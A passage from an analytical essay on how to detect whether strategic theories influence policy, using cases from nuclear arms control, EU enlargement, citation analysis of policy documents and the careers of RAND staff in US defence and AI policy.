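| Missile defence and space weapons | No new limits | New limits, linked to cuts in missiles | No new limits and no link |
| Heavy ICBMs | Special restrictions | No special restrictions | Special restrictions |
| Sea-launched cruise missiles | No limits | Ban above a range of 600 km | High limits outside the main treaty, with no verification |
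| Air-launched cruise missiles | Allow | Ban above a range of 600 km | Allowed, under generous counting rules |
| Mobile ICBMs | Ban | Allow | Allowed, with limits on movement |

The treaty required the Soviet Union to cut its heaviest missiles from 308 to 154. It counted each of the first 150 American bombers with cruise missiles as carrying ten of them, although a B-52 could carry 20. American officials thought these rules would let the United States deploy as many as 9,500 warheads and the Soviet Union about 7,000.

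The clearest evidence of rationalization is what officials said privately about mobile ICBMs. They admitted that these missiles were "potentially much more survivable than fixed ICBMs", which is a point in their favour on Schelling and Halperin's reasoning. But the United States could not target them effectively, and the officials treated that as a reason for a ban. In a discussion with Reagan about proposed limits on Soviet missiles, Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said, "We want to affect their force structure."

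Cameron concludes that strategic stability was "window dressing" on both sides and had no significant independent effect on the outcome. In his view the United States prevailed because it could hold out longer as the Soviet economy weakened. Mikhail Gorbachev wanted relief from the arms race, and later Western money, more than he wanted an even bargain.

The evidence for this is strong, but the American position had some basis in the original idea. Heavy ICBMs in silos were both dangerous and vulnerable, so applying the idea even-handedly would also have meant cutting them. Some experts in the Soviet foreign ministry supported the cuts for this reason.

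The language of stability also affected decisions in Washington. In December 1982 the House of Representatives voted to cut production funds for the MX, a new American ICBM that could carry up to twelve accurate warheads. The following spring a presidential commission recommended 100 MX missiles, along with a small mobile missile and further arms control, and said the package would promote stability. Congress then agreed to pay for a reduced version. Cameron's account suggests that the stability argument helped win those votes, even though Reagan had wanted the missile all along.

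### Three signs of rationalization

An obvious sign of rationalization is that the decision came before the model. Kennedy's administration was expanding the Minuteman programme two years before assured destruction became its main justification, and Reagan had proposed START before he said anything about stability. But policymakers can hold an idea before it has a name. In 1961 McNamara already wanted a protected reserve that could destroy Soviet cities, and he ranked urban and industrial targets among the most important. A historian who searched only for the words "assured destruction" would date his interest in the idea too late. Decisions can also remain open to change for years, as the later cut from 1,200 Minutemen to 1,000 shows.

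Selective use of a model is another sign that it justified a decision already made. The Reagan administration applied the theory of stability to Soviet heavy missiles and ignored it when it counted against American weapons. Yet people can have honest reasons to accept only part of a model. American negotiators argued that inspectors could not tell nuclear cruise missiles at sea from conventional ones, which was a real problem for any treaty limit. In private, officials also said that the weapon was "too valuable to trade away". Someone who heard only the public argument could not have known how much the second reason mattered. A model can also influence policy when only part of it is used. The 1961 guidance for the war plan adopted the option of sparing cities but did not secure the missile reserve that Kaufmann's argument required.

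The most telling sign is that policy stays the same when the model points the other way. Between the 1961 and 1963 plans, the expected number of high-urgency Soviet targets fell by almost two-fifths, and the number of American missiles planned fell by less than 1 percent. Someone who was really using the targets to set the size of the force would have had to explain why. Even here there are innocent explanations, such as caution about intelligence or the time it takes to change a production programme. (McNamara expected a new Minuteman to take about 26 months from order to deployment.)

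A model can also have influenced decisions when the number of weapons stayed constant, if that number would have risen without the model. The Minuteman force stayed at 1,000 in the later 1960s while the Joint Chiefs were still asking for superiority. Whether assured destruction made a difference in those years depends on how many more missiles McNamara would have had to concede without it.

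## The view that a borrowed vocabulary constrains later choices

On the third view, a model that had no effect on the original decision can still change which options people later think of or can defend. Even if McNamara settled on a missile force first and found his reasons afterwards, as the sceptics argue, he still gave those reasons to Congress and the services, who could use them in later arguments. Szalai, in *Wor(l)ds of Dr. Strangelove*, treats deterrence theory as a frame of reference that makes some policies possible and limits others. He adds that people can accept such an idea because they believe it or because it is useful to them.

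The evidence needed to show a model's influence depends on whether officials believe the model or merely find it useful. Officials who believe it may never consider an option that doesn't fit it, while those who merely find it useful may want that option badly but drop it because they have no acceptable way to argue for it.

### How ideas reach officials

The best-known evidence about belief comes from Carol Weiss, who thought that research mostly works by "enlightenment". Her *Knowledge Creep and Decision Accretion* (1980) describes interviews that she and two colleagues conducted with 155 senior officials in American federal, state and local mental health agencies. The interviewers asked the officials whether and how they consciously used social science research to reach decisions, and pressed for examples, by Weiss's account to the point of nagging.

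| Answer | Share of officials |
| --- | --- |
| Never | 11% |
| Not consciously | 22% |
| Yes, but described no use | 10% |
| Yes, with general uses | 50% |
| Yes, with specific uses | 7% |

Seven percent is about 11 people. One of them, a federal official, said a national institute had changed its emphasis because of data showing that most alcoholics could be treated as outpatients. The officials who gave general answers talked about keeping up with their field, setting a direction or understanding a problem. One of these answers shows how an idea can rule out an option. When someone proposed building more institutions for children, that official would reply that research had shown the children didn't need them.

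Weiss gives two reasons why so few officials could match a study to a decision. They had mixed what they learned from research with what they learned from colleagues, newspapers and experience, and could no longer separate the two. Many also did not think they made decisions. A local programme with too many applicants might phone a federal agency for advice, and a member of staff would improvise an answer. Three more cities would ask, the staff would repeat the answer, and it would become policy. Weiss's military example is Henry Kissinger's explanation of the false records that hid the American bombing of Cambodia. Kissinger said officials had devised the method for a single strike in March 1969 and later repeated it by rote. When policy builds up this way, nobody stops to consult a study, but the ideas people already hold can affect every step.

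The interviews are better evidence that officials absorb ideas than that those ideas change policy. Weiss considered whether officials gave the vaguer answers out of politeness and decided, from the rest of the interviews, that they were honest. But officials who can't say where an idea came from can't say what they would have done without it. The figure for specific uses may be low partly because it is hard to give an example on request. For *Determinants of using children's mental health research in policymaking*, Purtle, Nelson and colleagues asked 224 state officials in the winter of 2019–20 how often they used research in different ways. The average scores were almost identical: 12.1 for conceptual use, 12.0 for instrumental use and 12.1 for tactical, or symbolic, use.

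Desch similarly argues that nuclear strategists more often gave presidents a way of thinking than a doctrine. But according to Jackson, in *Book Review Roundtable*, a discussion of Desch's book *Cult of the Irrelevant*, Desch doubts that academic research "trickles down" and wants scholars to take their work directly to policymakers. Peter Dombrowski, one of the reviewers, thinks decision-makers mainly look for research that supports what they already believe.

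If Dombrowski is right, models will rarely change how officials think, but they could still limit what officials do. In Weiss's study, 15 percent of the officials said they looked for research to back up their arguments, often before a legislature that controlled their budget. Weiss suggested that people who adopt the language of research for this purpose may find their positions "subtly influenced by the structure of its rules".

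### Principles that nobody has to believe

Quentin Skinner, a Cambridge historian of political thought, developed the general argument in reply to the historian Lewis Namier. In *Moral principles and social change*, Skinner (2012) attributes to Namier the view that the principles politicians profess are rationalizations and therefore play no part in causing what politicians do. On this view, historians can leave those principles out of their explanations.

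Skinner argues that the second claim does not follow from the first, even if every politician is insincere. Someone who wants to justify a questionable action must choose a principle that the audience already respects and that could plausibly have motivated the action. They must then behave as if the principle were their real motive, or the justification stops working, so the principle limits what they can do even though it never motivated them.

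His best-known example is Lord Bolingbroke, who opposed the government of Robert Walpole in eighteenth-century Britain. As The New York Review of Books summarises the argument, Bolingbroke had to attack Walpole for corruption and relying on a standing army, because the political theory of the time identified these as the tools absolute rulers used to crush liberty. This is good evidence that accepted ideas limited what Bolingbroke could say. To show that they also limited what he did, a historian would need to find something he wanted to do but gave up.

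The political scientists Krebs and Jackson build a method on a similar idea in *Twisting tongues and twisting arms* (2007). They think persuasion is a poor explanation for political outcomes, partly because researchers cannot observe whether anyone has changed their mind. They propose studying rhetorical coercion instead. In rhetorical coercion, one side describes the situation to an audience that matters to both sides and draws from it a conclusion about what to do. Opponents can dispute the description, or accept it and dispute the conclusion. If they have no reply that the audience would accept, they have to give way, whatever they privately think.

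A defence minister might tell parliament that the country needs a new missile because it could survive an attack, so nobody would be tempted to fire first in a crisis. If she asks a year later for a second missile that is easy to destroy and accurate enough to hit the enemy's silos, her critics can quote her argument about stability back to her. She can reply that the second missile is safer than it looks, or that stability is not the only thing that matters. If parliament accepts neither answer, she does not get the second missile. A researcher can trace this without knowing whether she believed in stability, because the evidence is what she said, which replies were open to her and what happened.

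### The eastern enlargement of the European Union

Schimmelfennig, in *The Community Trap* (2001), examined a case in which governments do seem to have given something up. After the communist governments fell in 1989, the new democracies of Central and Eastern Europe asked to join the European Union (then the European Community). Of its twelve members, only Britain, Denmark and Germany wanted to commit early to admitting them. The applicants' economies were about 3 percent the size of the EU's, but their farm output was 30 percent of the EU's, and farm and regional payments took up about four-fifths of the EU budget, so Spain, Portugal, Greece and Ireland, the main beneficiaries, stood to lose money. France worried that the new members would side with Germany.

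The applicants could not force the EU to admit them. The EU accounted for roughly 40 to 65 percent of most applicants' trade, while the applicants accounted for no more than about 5 percent, on average, of its members' external trade. The first agreements, in December 1991, were what one would expect from these interests. They offered association, with freer trade in most industrial goods, but protected the EU's farmers and its textile, coal and steel producers, and did not promise membership. Yet in June 1993 the EU's leaders agreed in Copenhagen that the associated countries "shall become members", and in March 1998 they opened negotiations with five of them. Schimmelfennig argues that neither the members' interests nor their bargaining power had changed in a way that could explain this.

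His explanation is that supporters of enlargement held its opponents to their own earlier language. The founding treaty let "any European state" apply, and for decades leaders had praised the ideal of a united, democratic continent. This required nothing of them while the Soviet bloc existed. After 1989 the applicants and their allies pointed out that EU policy did not match these words. Jacques Delors, president of the European Commission (the EU's executive), criticised governments for making "fine speeches with a sob in your voice on Sunday" and then opposing trade concessions on Monday. Margaret Thatcher said that Europeans could not call these countries part of Europe and then refuse to admit them. Her government probably hoped that a larger Community would be looser, but that motive did not make the argument easier to answer.

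The opponents had three replies. They could reject the ideal, but it was the basis of their own membership. They could question the supporters' sincerity, which might have worked against Britain but not against Germany or the Commission, because both also wanted closer integration. Or they could say the applicants were not ready. This was true in the early 1990s, but the supporters were asking only for a promise of eventual membership.

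The opponents therefore conceded a little at a time. French President Mitterrand disliked the idea of enlargement but, according to his adviser Hubert Védrine, felt morally awkward about resisting it. In 1991 France signed treaties with Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia that supported their wish to join, but it continued to obstruct any commitment by the Community as a whole. Hungary's prime minister said publicly that he trusted Mitterrand's word. The Commission, without authority from the member states, added a reference to eventual membership to the draft association agreements, and no government formally objected.

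Schimmelfennig relied mostly on evidence of governments' preferences from before 1993, to separate what they wanted from what they said once the argument was under way. He admits he has no direct evidence that concern for reputation changed the outcome. The main sign of rhetorical coercion is silence, which can have other causes. The early promises were largely symbolic, governments expected a long time to pass before they had to keep them, and each still had a veto over the final treaties.

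At several summits, governments hardly discussed the goal of membership but fought hard over minor trade concessions. They clearly weren't indifferent to the applicants, although they may have cared more about immediate costs than distant ones. If they planned to refuse membership later, they never did so, and all ten associated countries had joined by 2007.

### Finding an option that someone gave up

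To show that a vocabulary constrained its users, a researcher has to find an option that they wanted but gave up because the vocabulary ruled it out. The enlargement case comes close to meeting this test. Nine governments preferred association without membership and had already secured it, but they gave it up. The only doubt is whether the vocabulary was the reason.

Applying this argument to strategic models takes one more step, because the claim is that theorists supplied the words, whereas the language of European unity came from a treaty and decades of speeches. If a government decided against buying a missile because it had adopted the term "strategic stability", the theorists influenced that decision only if the government would otherwise have used a vocabulary that allowed the purchase.

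An obvious objection to this view is that nothing could refute it. Its defenders can say that the words constrained a government that followed its professed principles, and that a government that didn't must have reinterpreted them. American officials in the START talks interpreted "stability" to fit the weapons they wanted to keep, and it is hard to name a weapon they gave up because of that principle.

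Schimmelfennig accepts that people under pressure will try to reinterpret the words, but he argues that this is harder when the standard is clear and consistent, and when others can show that the speaker used to say something different. These conditions make the view testable. It would be undermined if governments often endorsed a clear standard in public and then ignored it in front of the same audience without consequences.

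This is a good reply, provided that researchers judge how clear a standard is before they look at the outcome. Otherwise, whenever a standard fails, they can say it was vague. The EU's standard was definite enough for Schimmelfennig to compare it with ratings of political freedom by Freedom House, an American research organisation. All five countries the EU chose for the first negotiations had the top score for political rights, and four of the five it left out did not. The exception was Lithuania, whose ratings for political rights and civil liberties were as good as those of the chosen five. The Commission justified excluding Lithuania mainly by the country's weak economy.

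The trade talks are harder for him to explain. Delors and others appealed to the same ideals there, yet Portugal still blocked concessions on textiles, France on beef and Spain on steel. The language of European unity made it hard for governments to refuse membership in principle but left them free to bargain over the terms. If strategic vocabularies work the same way, they should constrain declaratory policy more than war plans or procurement.

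The audience also has to share the principle. Ukraine applied to join the EU days after Russia's full-scale invasion began in 2022, and Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Can rhetorical action open the door to the next EU enlargement* describes President Zelenskyy making the same kind of appeal to European values. *Rhetorical action in a liberal international order in crisis* (Leuffen, Dimitrova and colleagues, 2024) found that Schimmelfennig's theory still held up well, but called for a clearer account of when it applies, partly because populist and non-liberal forces had grown stronger. A government whose voters no longer care about those values can reject them outright, which the nine governments of the early 1990s could not do.

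Speakers can also sometimes escape the constraints of a borrowed vocabulary by changing it, as McNamara did when he moved from "no cities" to "assured destruction." The earlier language had already caused a furor, so he probably lost little by abandoning it.

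## What citations and shared wording in policy documents show

An easy way to look for a model's influence is to search policy documents for citations of it or passages that repeat its wording. But a citation alone does not show whether the model changed a decision or was only used to support one already made. To interpret citations, researchers need to know how often policy documents cite models that had no influence and how often influential models go uncited.

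### From document to citation

Tracing citations involves collecting policy documents, extracting their references, matching each reference to a publication, and classifying what the citation does in the text. Software now does most of the first three steps, but classification still requires human readers, and the largest studies omit it.

Yin, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Science as a Public Good*, started with about 6 million pages on US government websites that the Bing search engine ranked as most important. They kept the PDF files, a little over a quarter of the pages, and removed those that were research papers. One program extracted every string of text that looked like a reference, and another looked for the two closest matches in a large catalogue of publications. The second program accepted the closest match only if it scored clearly better than the second-closest, which is normally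 wrong and so shows how well a wrong match can score by chance.

Overton, a searchable index of policy documents launched in 2019, includes documents that have no bibliography. According to Overton's *How are scholarly references matched in policy documents?*, its software scores each paragraph for signs of a reference, such as author names or "et al." It then searches for the likely references in Crossref, a register of scholarly publications. The company aims for at least 98 percent of matches to be correct and for the software to find at least 80 percent of references. The software generally cannot match a scholarly paper that Crossref does not list, which is a problem for anyone tracing strategists' memoranda.

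### What Overton covers

*Overton* (Szomszor and Adie, 2022) describes a database of 4.5 million documents collected from the public websites of more than 30,000 governments, think tanks, charities and international bodies. The company that runs the database employs Adie and paid for the study. Its software found no scholarly references in 88 percent of the PDFs, and 4 percent of the PDFs contained 89 percent of all the references it found.

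*Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (Murat, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the database has since grown to 17.5 million documents. Governments published 86 percent of them, but only 4.7 percent of government documents cite any research, compared with 31 percent of think-tank documents. An analyst who counts both kinds together could mistake strategists citing each other for influence on a government.

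The collection has large gaps. Two-thirds of the documents are in English, 40 percent come from the United States, and few date from before 2009. The software misses many references in Chinese and Japanese, so a lack of recorded citations in those languages is weak evidence of what officials in Beijing read. Murat and colleagues found that documents on war and peace are more likely to cite other policy documents than to cite research. A race model could therefore reach a ministry through a think-tank report, and the ministry would cite only the report.

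*Science cited in policy documents* (2024) found that 3.9 percent of some 18 million publications had at least one policy citation, so it is normal for a strategic model to have no citations in Overton.

Szomszor and Adie tested whether Overton's citation counts reflect influence by comparing them with what British researchers had told their funders about 67,702 projects. The correlation between citations and reported policy influence was 0.42, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This only modestly supports using the counts to measure influence, because researchers could report a citation as influence. Comparing the counts with expert ratings of universities' wider impact gave mixed results, with no statistically significant relationship for politics and international studies. But those ratings covered every kind of impact, so they were a poor test of influence on policy.

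### Who cites what

Yin and colleagues found 353,977 publications cited in 39,618 US government documents. Of the cited papers from 2005 to 2014, 16.3 percent were in the top 1 percent of their field and year for citations by other researchers. This suggests officials don't choose their sources at random, but famous papers are also the easiest to find when someone needs a citation. Yin and colleagues call references a proxy for use and leave open how officials used the research.

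Furnas, LaPira and Wang (2025), in *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy*, examined 49,345 reports and hearing documents from committees of the US Congress, and 191,118 documents from 121 think tanks with a clear ideological leaning. Documents from committees under Democratic control were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science as those from committees under Republican control. Documents from left-leaning think tanks were more than five times as likely to cite science as those from right-leaning ones. When a committee passed from Republican to Democratic control, its citations of science rose by an average of 196 over the next two-year Congress.

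The parties also cited different papers. Of the papers that congressional documents cited at least twice, both parties cited 31 percent, rather than the 59 percent expected if party made no difference. The gap remained when the researchers compared documents with nearly identical titles. In one pair on the minimum wage, a left-leaning think tank cited work on how the effects vary across the population, while a right-leaning one cited work almost entirely on employment. Together they cited 62 papers, with only one in common.

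Published research hardly changes when a committee changes hands, so most of the jump in citations probably comes from the people in charge. This fits the sceptics' view that politicians choose research to suit their positions, but doesn't prove it, because a think tank that cares mainly about jobs may still learn something from the papers it reads on jobs. Furnas and colleagues leave the task of separating "substantive" from "strategic" uses to later work. They did check whether political grandstanding explained the difference between the parties, and found little sign that it did.

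A similar test would be useful for strategic models. If a defence ministry's citations changed with each new minister while the literature stayed the same, the citations would be weak evidence that the literature was driving policy.

### What each citation is for

To classify citations, someone has to read the passages around them. Yu, Murat and colleagues (2023), in *How can policy document mentions to scholarly papers be interpreted?*, did this for a sample from Altmetric, an older database. They drew up to five records from each of 187 sources, 885 in all, and had to discard 29 percent. Some documents had disappeared from the web, some were not policy documents, and in 7 percent of the records the coders could not find the paper in the document that supposedly cited it. They sorted the rest by purpose:

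| Purpose of the citation | Share |
| --- | --- |
| To support an argument | 41.2% |
| To give the source of a fact, figure, idea or method | 21.0% |
| To offer background or further reading | 18.3% |
| To build on the paper's content | 7.5% |
| Unclear, mostly because the paper appears only in a reference list | 11.6% |

These shares do not describe policy documents as a whole, because the sample gave a small institute as much weight as a large ministry. The purpose was also difficult to judge. In an early trial the coders agreed only 53 percent of the time, though a check after they revised the categories found 92 percent agreement.

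Some of the 41 percent of citations that support an argument may also reflect influence, since an official may well cite the study that changed their mind. Newson, Rychetnik and colleagues (2018), in *Does citation matter?*, had trouble separating the two when they read 86 documents on childhood obesity policy from the Australian state of New South Wales. One plan said that officials had adapted a programme for overweight children from an existing one, and cited research on it, which is good evidence of influence. The same plan cited a 1988 study for the point that parents' involvement matters, but the researchers could not tell whether the study had shaped the programme or was cited only to support that point.

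Newson and colleagues also found influence that counting citations would miss. Some documents repeated research findings without naming a source. Others cited a review that the health ministry had commissioned, but not the studies inside it. They conclude that a citation shows the research was accessible and relevant, and that citation searches are best used to find cases worth investigating by other means.

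### How a count can mislead

These errors can be large. Suppose two models of deterrence could each have influenced 100 decisions, with one document recording each decision. Model A is famous and easy to quote, while model B reaches officials mostly through briefings.

| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decisions the model influenced | 5 | 20 |
| Citations in those documents | 4 | 2 |
| Decisions it did not influence | 95 | 80 |
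| Citations in those documents | 26 | 4 |
| Total citations | 30 | 6 |

Model A has five times as many citations as model B, but B influenced four times as many decisions. Treating every citation as influence would be wrong for 26 of A's 30 citations, and looking only at citations would miss 18 of the 20 decisions that B changed.

A citation of B is still some evidence of influence. It appears in 10 percent of the documents where B had influence and 5 percent of those where it had none, so finding one raises the chance that B influenced the decision from 20 percent to 33 percent. Finding none lowers the chance only to 19 percent, because officials rarely cite B even when it influences them.

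Better software would not solve this. If a database missed one citation in five, the totals would fall to about 24 and 5, and model A would still look far more influential.

### Copied wording

Researchers use text-reuse methods to look for influence that isn't cited. A program compares two documents, finds long runs of shared words, and scores how similar the passages are, usually allowing for small changes. These methods suit American bills because Congress publishes them and legislators often borrow wording from each other.

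The Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, shows why comparing the wording of bills is useful. According to Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp's *Cracking the black box of lawmaking* (2015), the bill that became the law started as a seven-page proposal on mortgage help for military personnel and ended at more than 900 pages. Readers can't tell from the original sponsor's name who wrote the health provisions, so the researchers compared the law with other bills section by section. According to LegBranch's *Machine learning improves our understanding of how laws are made*, many legislators get their proposals enacted only as "hitchhikers" on a larger bill, so someone whose own bill failed may have contributed part of a law.

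The method detects shared wording better than shared ideas. Wilkerson and colleagues point out that the law's requirement to buy health insurance first appeared in Congress in Republican bills of 1993, and later in a Massachusetts reform. If a drafter took the idea from those bills but put it in new words, a program would find little matching text. Two bills can also share wording without one having copied the other, because both legislators used the same standard legal phrase or a draft from the same lobby group.

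Text-reuse detection would probably work best on speeches when used to trace the influence of strategic models. Kaufmann wrote for McNamara, so a comparison of his RAND papers with the "no cities" address might well find shared phrases. The same method could easily miss the exemption for national command centres in the 1961 guidance, because military planners may have put the idea in their own words. That exemption is better evidence of RAND's influence on the war plan than a shared phrase in a speech would be.

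### A search for *Racing to the Precipice*

The AI race model that Armstrong and colleagues released in 2013 is old enough for policy documents to have cited it. A web search on December 6, 2026 used the paper's title in quotation marks, followed by the words: Armstrong Bostrom Shulman cited in government report AI race. It returned 20 results, and none of the excerpts showed a policy document citing the paper. Policy documents may still cite it, because search excerpts seldom include footnotes. The search therefore can't show how often governments and think tanks cite the paper, and it found no citations to classify.

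It did turn up several publications whose references would be worth checking:

- the UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks*, a discussion paper
- a report on AI by an international group of researchers, with a secretariat provided by the UK government
- Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers commissioned with RAND
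- a 2026 report from IFP, an American think tank, on international coordination to "pace" the automation of AI research

To trace citations properly, a researcher would search the full text of each document for "Precipice" and "Armstrong", since footnotes often shorten titles. They would count citations of both the 2013 report and the 2016 journal article, counting government and think tank documents separately. For each citation, they would record whether the document used the model to argue for cooperation or to justify racing.

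The search did not cover later race papers. Two of them, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, came out in 2026. According to Szomszor and Adie's figures, the research that policy documents cite is about ten years old on average. AI policy may move faster, but we could still infer almost nothing about either paper's eventual influence from a low count now.

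### Why security policy is a hard case

Even for childhood obesity, Newson and colleagues had to ask the health ministry for 28 percent of the documents they read, because those documents were not public. They did not look for cabinet briefing notes or minutes of internal meetings, which were likely to be confidential.

Overton collects only what is on the public web, so it misses unpublished papers, which are often the ones that matter most in security policy. A similar database in 1962 would have contained McNamara's speech at Ann Arbor, but not his secret speech in Athens, Ellsberg's draft guidance or the Joint Chiefs' instructions for the new war plan. The best evidence that strategists changed the plan became public only later.

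Secrecy also makes the public sample unrepresentative. Governments publish speeches and strategy papers to persuade people, so these documents mostly show declaratory policy, and their writers have reason to borrow respectable arguments. A count of the word "stability" in American statements about the START talks would have been high, but it would not have captured the reasons officials gave in private.

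Declassification only partly corrects this, because officials writing secret memoranda have little need for footnotes and many exchanges are never written down. Kaufmann could persuade a general in a briefing without being cited in anything the general later signed.

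## Whether strategists who take office bring their models with them

A strategist who takes a government job can use a model in a plan or a budget without citing anyone. Researchers therefore also look at where officials worked before, what they argued there, and what changed after they took office.

### From RAND to the Pentagon

Alain Enthoven joined RAND in 1956 and by 1959 was frustrated that its studies seemed to end up in the files with no visible result, as he recalled in the LBJ Presidential Library's *Oral History Transcript* (1968). His superior, Charles Hitch, suggested that he take a year's leave and see the Pentagon for himself. Enthoven started in its research and engineering office in May 1960, while Eisenhower was still president. After Kennedy's election, McNamara made Hitch the Pentagon's comptroller, in charge of its budget, and Hitch phoned Enthoven almost at once to ask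 for his help.

Journalists called McNamara's young analysts the "whiz kids". They and other RAND colleagues held government posts for decades:

| Name | At RAND | Main government posts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Charles Hitch | Head of economics | Comptroller of the Defense Department, 1961–65 |
| Alain Enthoven | Analyst from 1956 | Deputy comptroller for systems analysis from 1961, assistant secretary from 1965 |
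| Henry Rowen | Economist, and RAND's president from 1967 | Deputy assistant secretary for international security affairs from 1961 |
| William Kaufmann | Political scientist | Consultant and speechwriter under seven defense secretaries, from 1961 |
| James Schlesinger | Economist | Secretary of defense, 1973–75 |
| Andrew Marshall | Analyst from 1949 | Director of the Office of Net Assessment, 1973–2015 |

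Hitch and Enthoven installed the Planning, Programming and Budgeting System (PPBS). The old budget listed spending by type, such as personnel or procurement. The Joint Chiefs recommended forces and the budget staff recommended spending totals, but neither linked the two. Under the new system, analysts grouped weapons from all the services by mission, such as strategic retaliation, attached the full cost to each group, and gave the secretary several alternatives. Enthoven (2019), in *How Systems Analysis, Cost-Effectiveness Analysis, or Benefit-Cost Analysis First Became Influential*, adds that a five-year programme linked strategies to forces and forces to budgets.

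The career evidence is strong here. Hitch and his RAND colleague Roland McKean had written a book that, according to Acquisition Talk's *The issue of centralized control in defense budgeting* (2019), launched the reforms. Enthoven and Rowen had also worked on the subject while at RAND, in *Defense Planning and Organization* (1961). Hitch then got the one post from which he could change the budget. But McNamara had made his name at Ford with similar financial controls, and a 1958 law had already strengthened the secretary's authority over the services, so he might have built something like PPBS without Hitch.

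PPBS is also a method of comparing weapons, and analysts can use it without predicting what a rival will do. Enthoven gave one example of how a strategic model could enter the analysis. McNamara asked him and the secretary of the Army to reconcile their calculations about defending American cities against Soviet missiles. They found that most of their dozens of disagreements made little difference. The Soviet Union's reaction to the defence mattered most, and people had hardly considered it. This looks like conceptual use, though Enthoven was describing his own work, and the Johnson administration still announced a limited missile defence in 1967.

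### Schlesinger, Marshall and Kaufmann

People from the same institution may not share the same ideas. In 1963 and 1964 Schlesinger worked with McKean on a critique of centralised defence budgeting. McKean had come to fear that PPBS could suppress alternatives and neglect costs, the opposite of what Enthoven said it was for. Acquisition Talk reports that Schlesinger's part in congressional hearings on the system then greatly advanced his career.

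Schlesinger, who had worked at RAND, promoted limited nuclear options as secretary of defense, and journalists named the resulting 1974 policy after him. Nixon had wanted such options before he appointed Schlesinger, and might have found another secretary to pursue them. The policy's resemblance to RAND's earlier work on controlled nuclear war therefore doesn't prove that Schlesinger's career explains it.

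Marshall's Office of Net Assessment compared the military strengths and weaknesses of the United States with those of its rivals. Schutte (2012) argues in *Casting Net Assessment* that most of Marshall's formative ideas had emerged before he entered government, which would mean he brought them with him. By 2012 he had served twelve defense secretaries. They probably did not all keep him because they already agreed with him, but a secretary could have kept him and ignored his advice. Schutte calls Marshall a driving force behind modern American strategic thought, but the biography ends before the office opened, so it cannot show which decisions the office changed.

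Kaufmann wrote about nuclear strategy for one secretary after another, but Li argues that he was never fully convinced by the scenarios of nuclear war and preferred to spend money on conventional forces. He said so more boldly after he moved to the Brookings Institution, a think tank. A historian with only a list of his jobs would assume that he had spent his years with the secretaries promoting RAND's nuclear ideas.

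### Routes into AI policy

Jason Matheny has worked at several of the institutions that supply people and ideas to American AI policy. According to *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023), he directed a research agency for the US intelligence services and then founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. He later led White House policy on technology and national security, and became RAND's president in July 2022.

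RAND's new work on AI relied partly on money from Open Philanthropy, a funder backed by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It gave RAND $5.5 million, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*, and later another $10.5 million, according to Open Philanthropy. Matheny could spend both gifts as he chose, and he used part of the money to train people for technology policy. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* records a further $2.5 million in May 2025.

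The Horizon Institute for Public Service places specialists in government more directly. Its fellows work in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks for up to two years. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) reports more than 100 fellows and alumni. A 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay such fellows' salaries. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that Horizon began with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy and that two of its leaders had worked at CSET. Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices, six in Democratic ones, and others in the Defense and Commerce departments and the White House.

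In October 2023 Politico reported that three senators leading work on AI legislation each had a fellow funded by Open Philanthropy. A fourth senator, Richard Blumenthal, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI (Lazzaro 2023, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*). Critics saw a conflict of interest, because Open Philanthropy had ties to AI companies and wanted Congress to focus on long-term risks. Horizon told the Washington Examiner that it takes no policy positions and that host offices direct the fellows' work. It also says it does not screen applicants for ideology, and some fellows have published essays against apocalyptic views of AI.

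Officials also move between government and AI companies. Michael Kratsios was US chief technology officer in Trump's first term, then became an executive at Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. He returned to government in 2025 to run the White House science office. Tarun Chhabra went from CSET to Biden's National Security Council and then to Anthropic.

### RAND and Biden's executive order

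President Biden signed an executive order on AI on October 30, 2023. Its fourth section required companies to tell the government about their training of the most powerful models and the results of safety tests. In December Politico reported that RAND had played a key part in writing the order.

Ted Cruz (2024), the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, repeated the claims in a letter to Matheny. According to Cruz, Politico had reported that RAND staff supplied "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in the fourth section. He added that the order included all six recommendations a RAND official had made to Congress that September, and that Matheny helped oversee Anthropic as a trustee. Cruz opposed the order and argued that it protected established AI companies.

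RAND's spokesperson described a smaller role, providing initial recommendations for some provisions. But according to the Washington Examiner, Matheny told staff in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed" export controls and an executive action due the following week.

The two sides therefore agree that RAND contributed and disagree about how much. The six matching recommendations are fairly weak evidence that RAND affected the content, because a long order will match many lists of proposals, and RAND's official may have known what the White House was already planning. Written drafts would be much better evidence. Even then, the White House might have decided to require reports from AI companies and asked RAND only for the technical details. Comparing the White House's own drafts from before and after RAND's contribution would help settle this.

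### Staff under Trump

Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025 and recruited his main AI advisers from venture capital. David Sacks became the first "AI czar". *Trump says he will appoint a new AI adviser, without providing details* (2026) reports that Sacks stepped down in the spring of 2026 but remained an outside adviser, and that he shared Trump's scepticism about new regulation. Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, played a central part in the administration's AI action plan. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down*, reports that Krishnan left at the end of June to start an outside institution on AI policy.

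In October 2026 Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as the next AI czar. Clayton would lead a new "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI, according to *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (Duster, 2026). Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would also be members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

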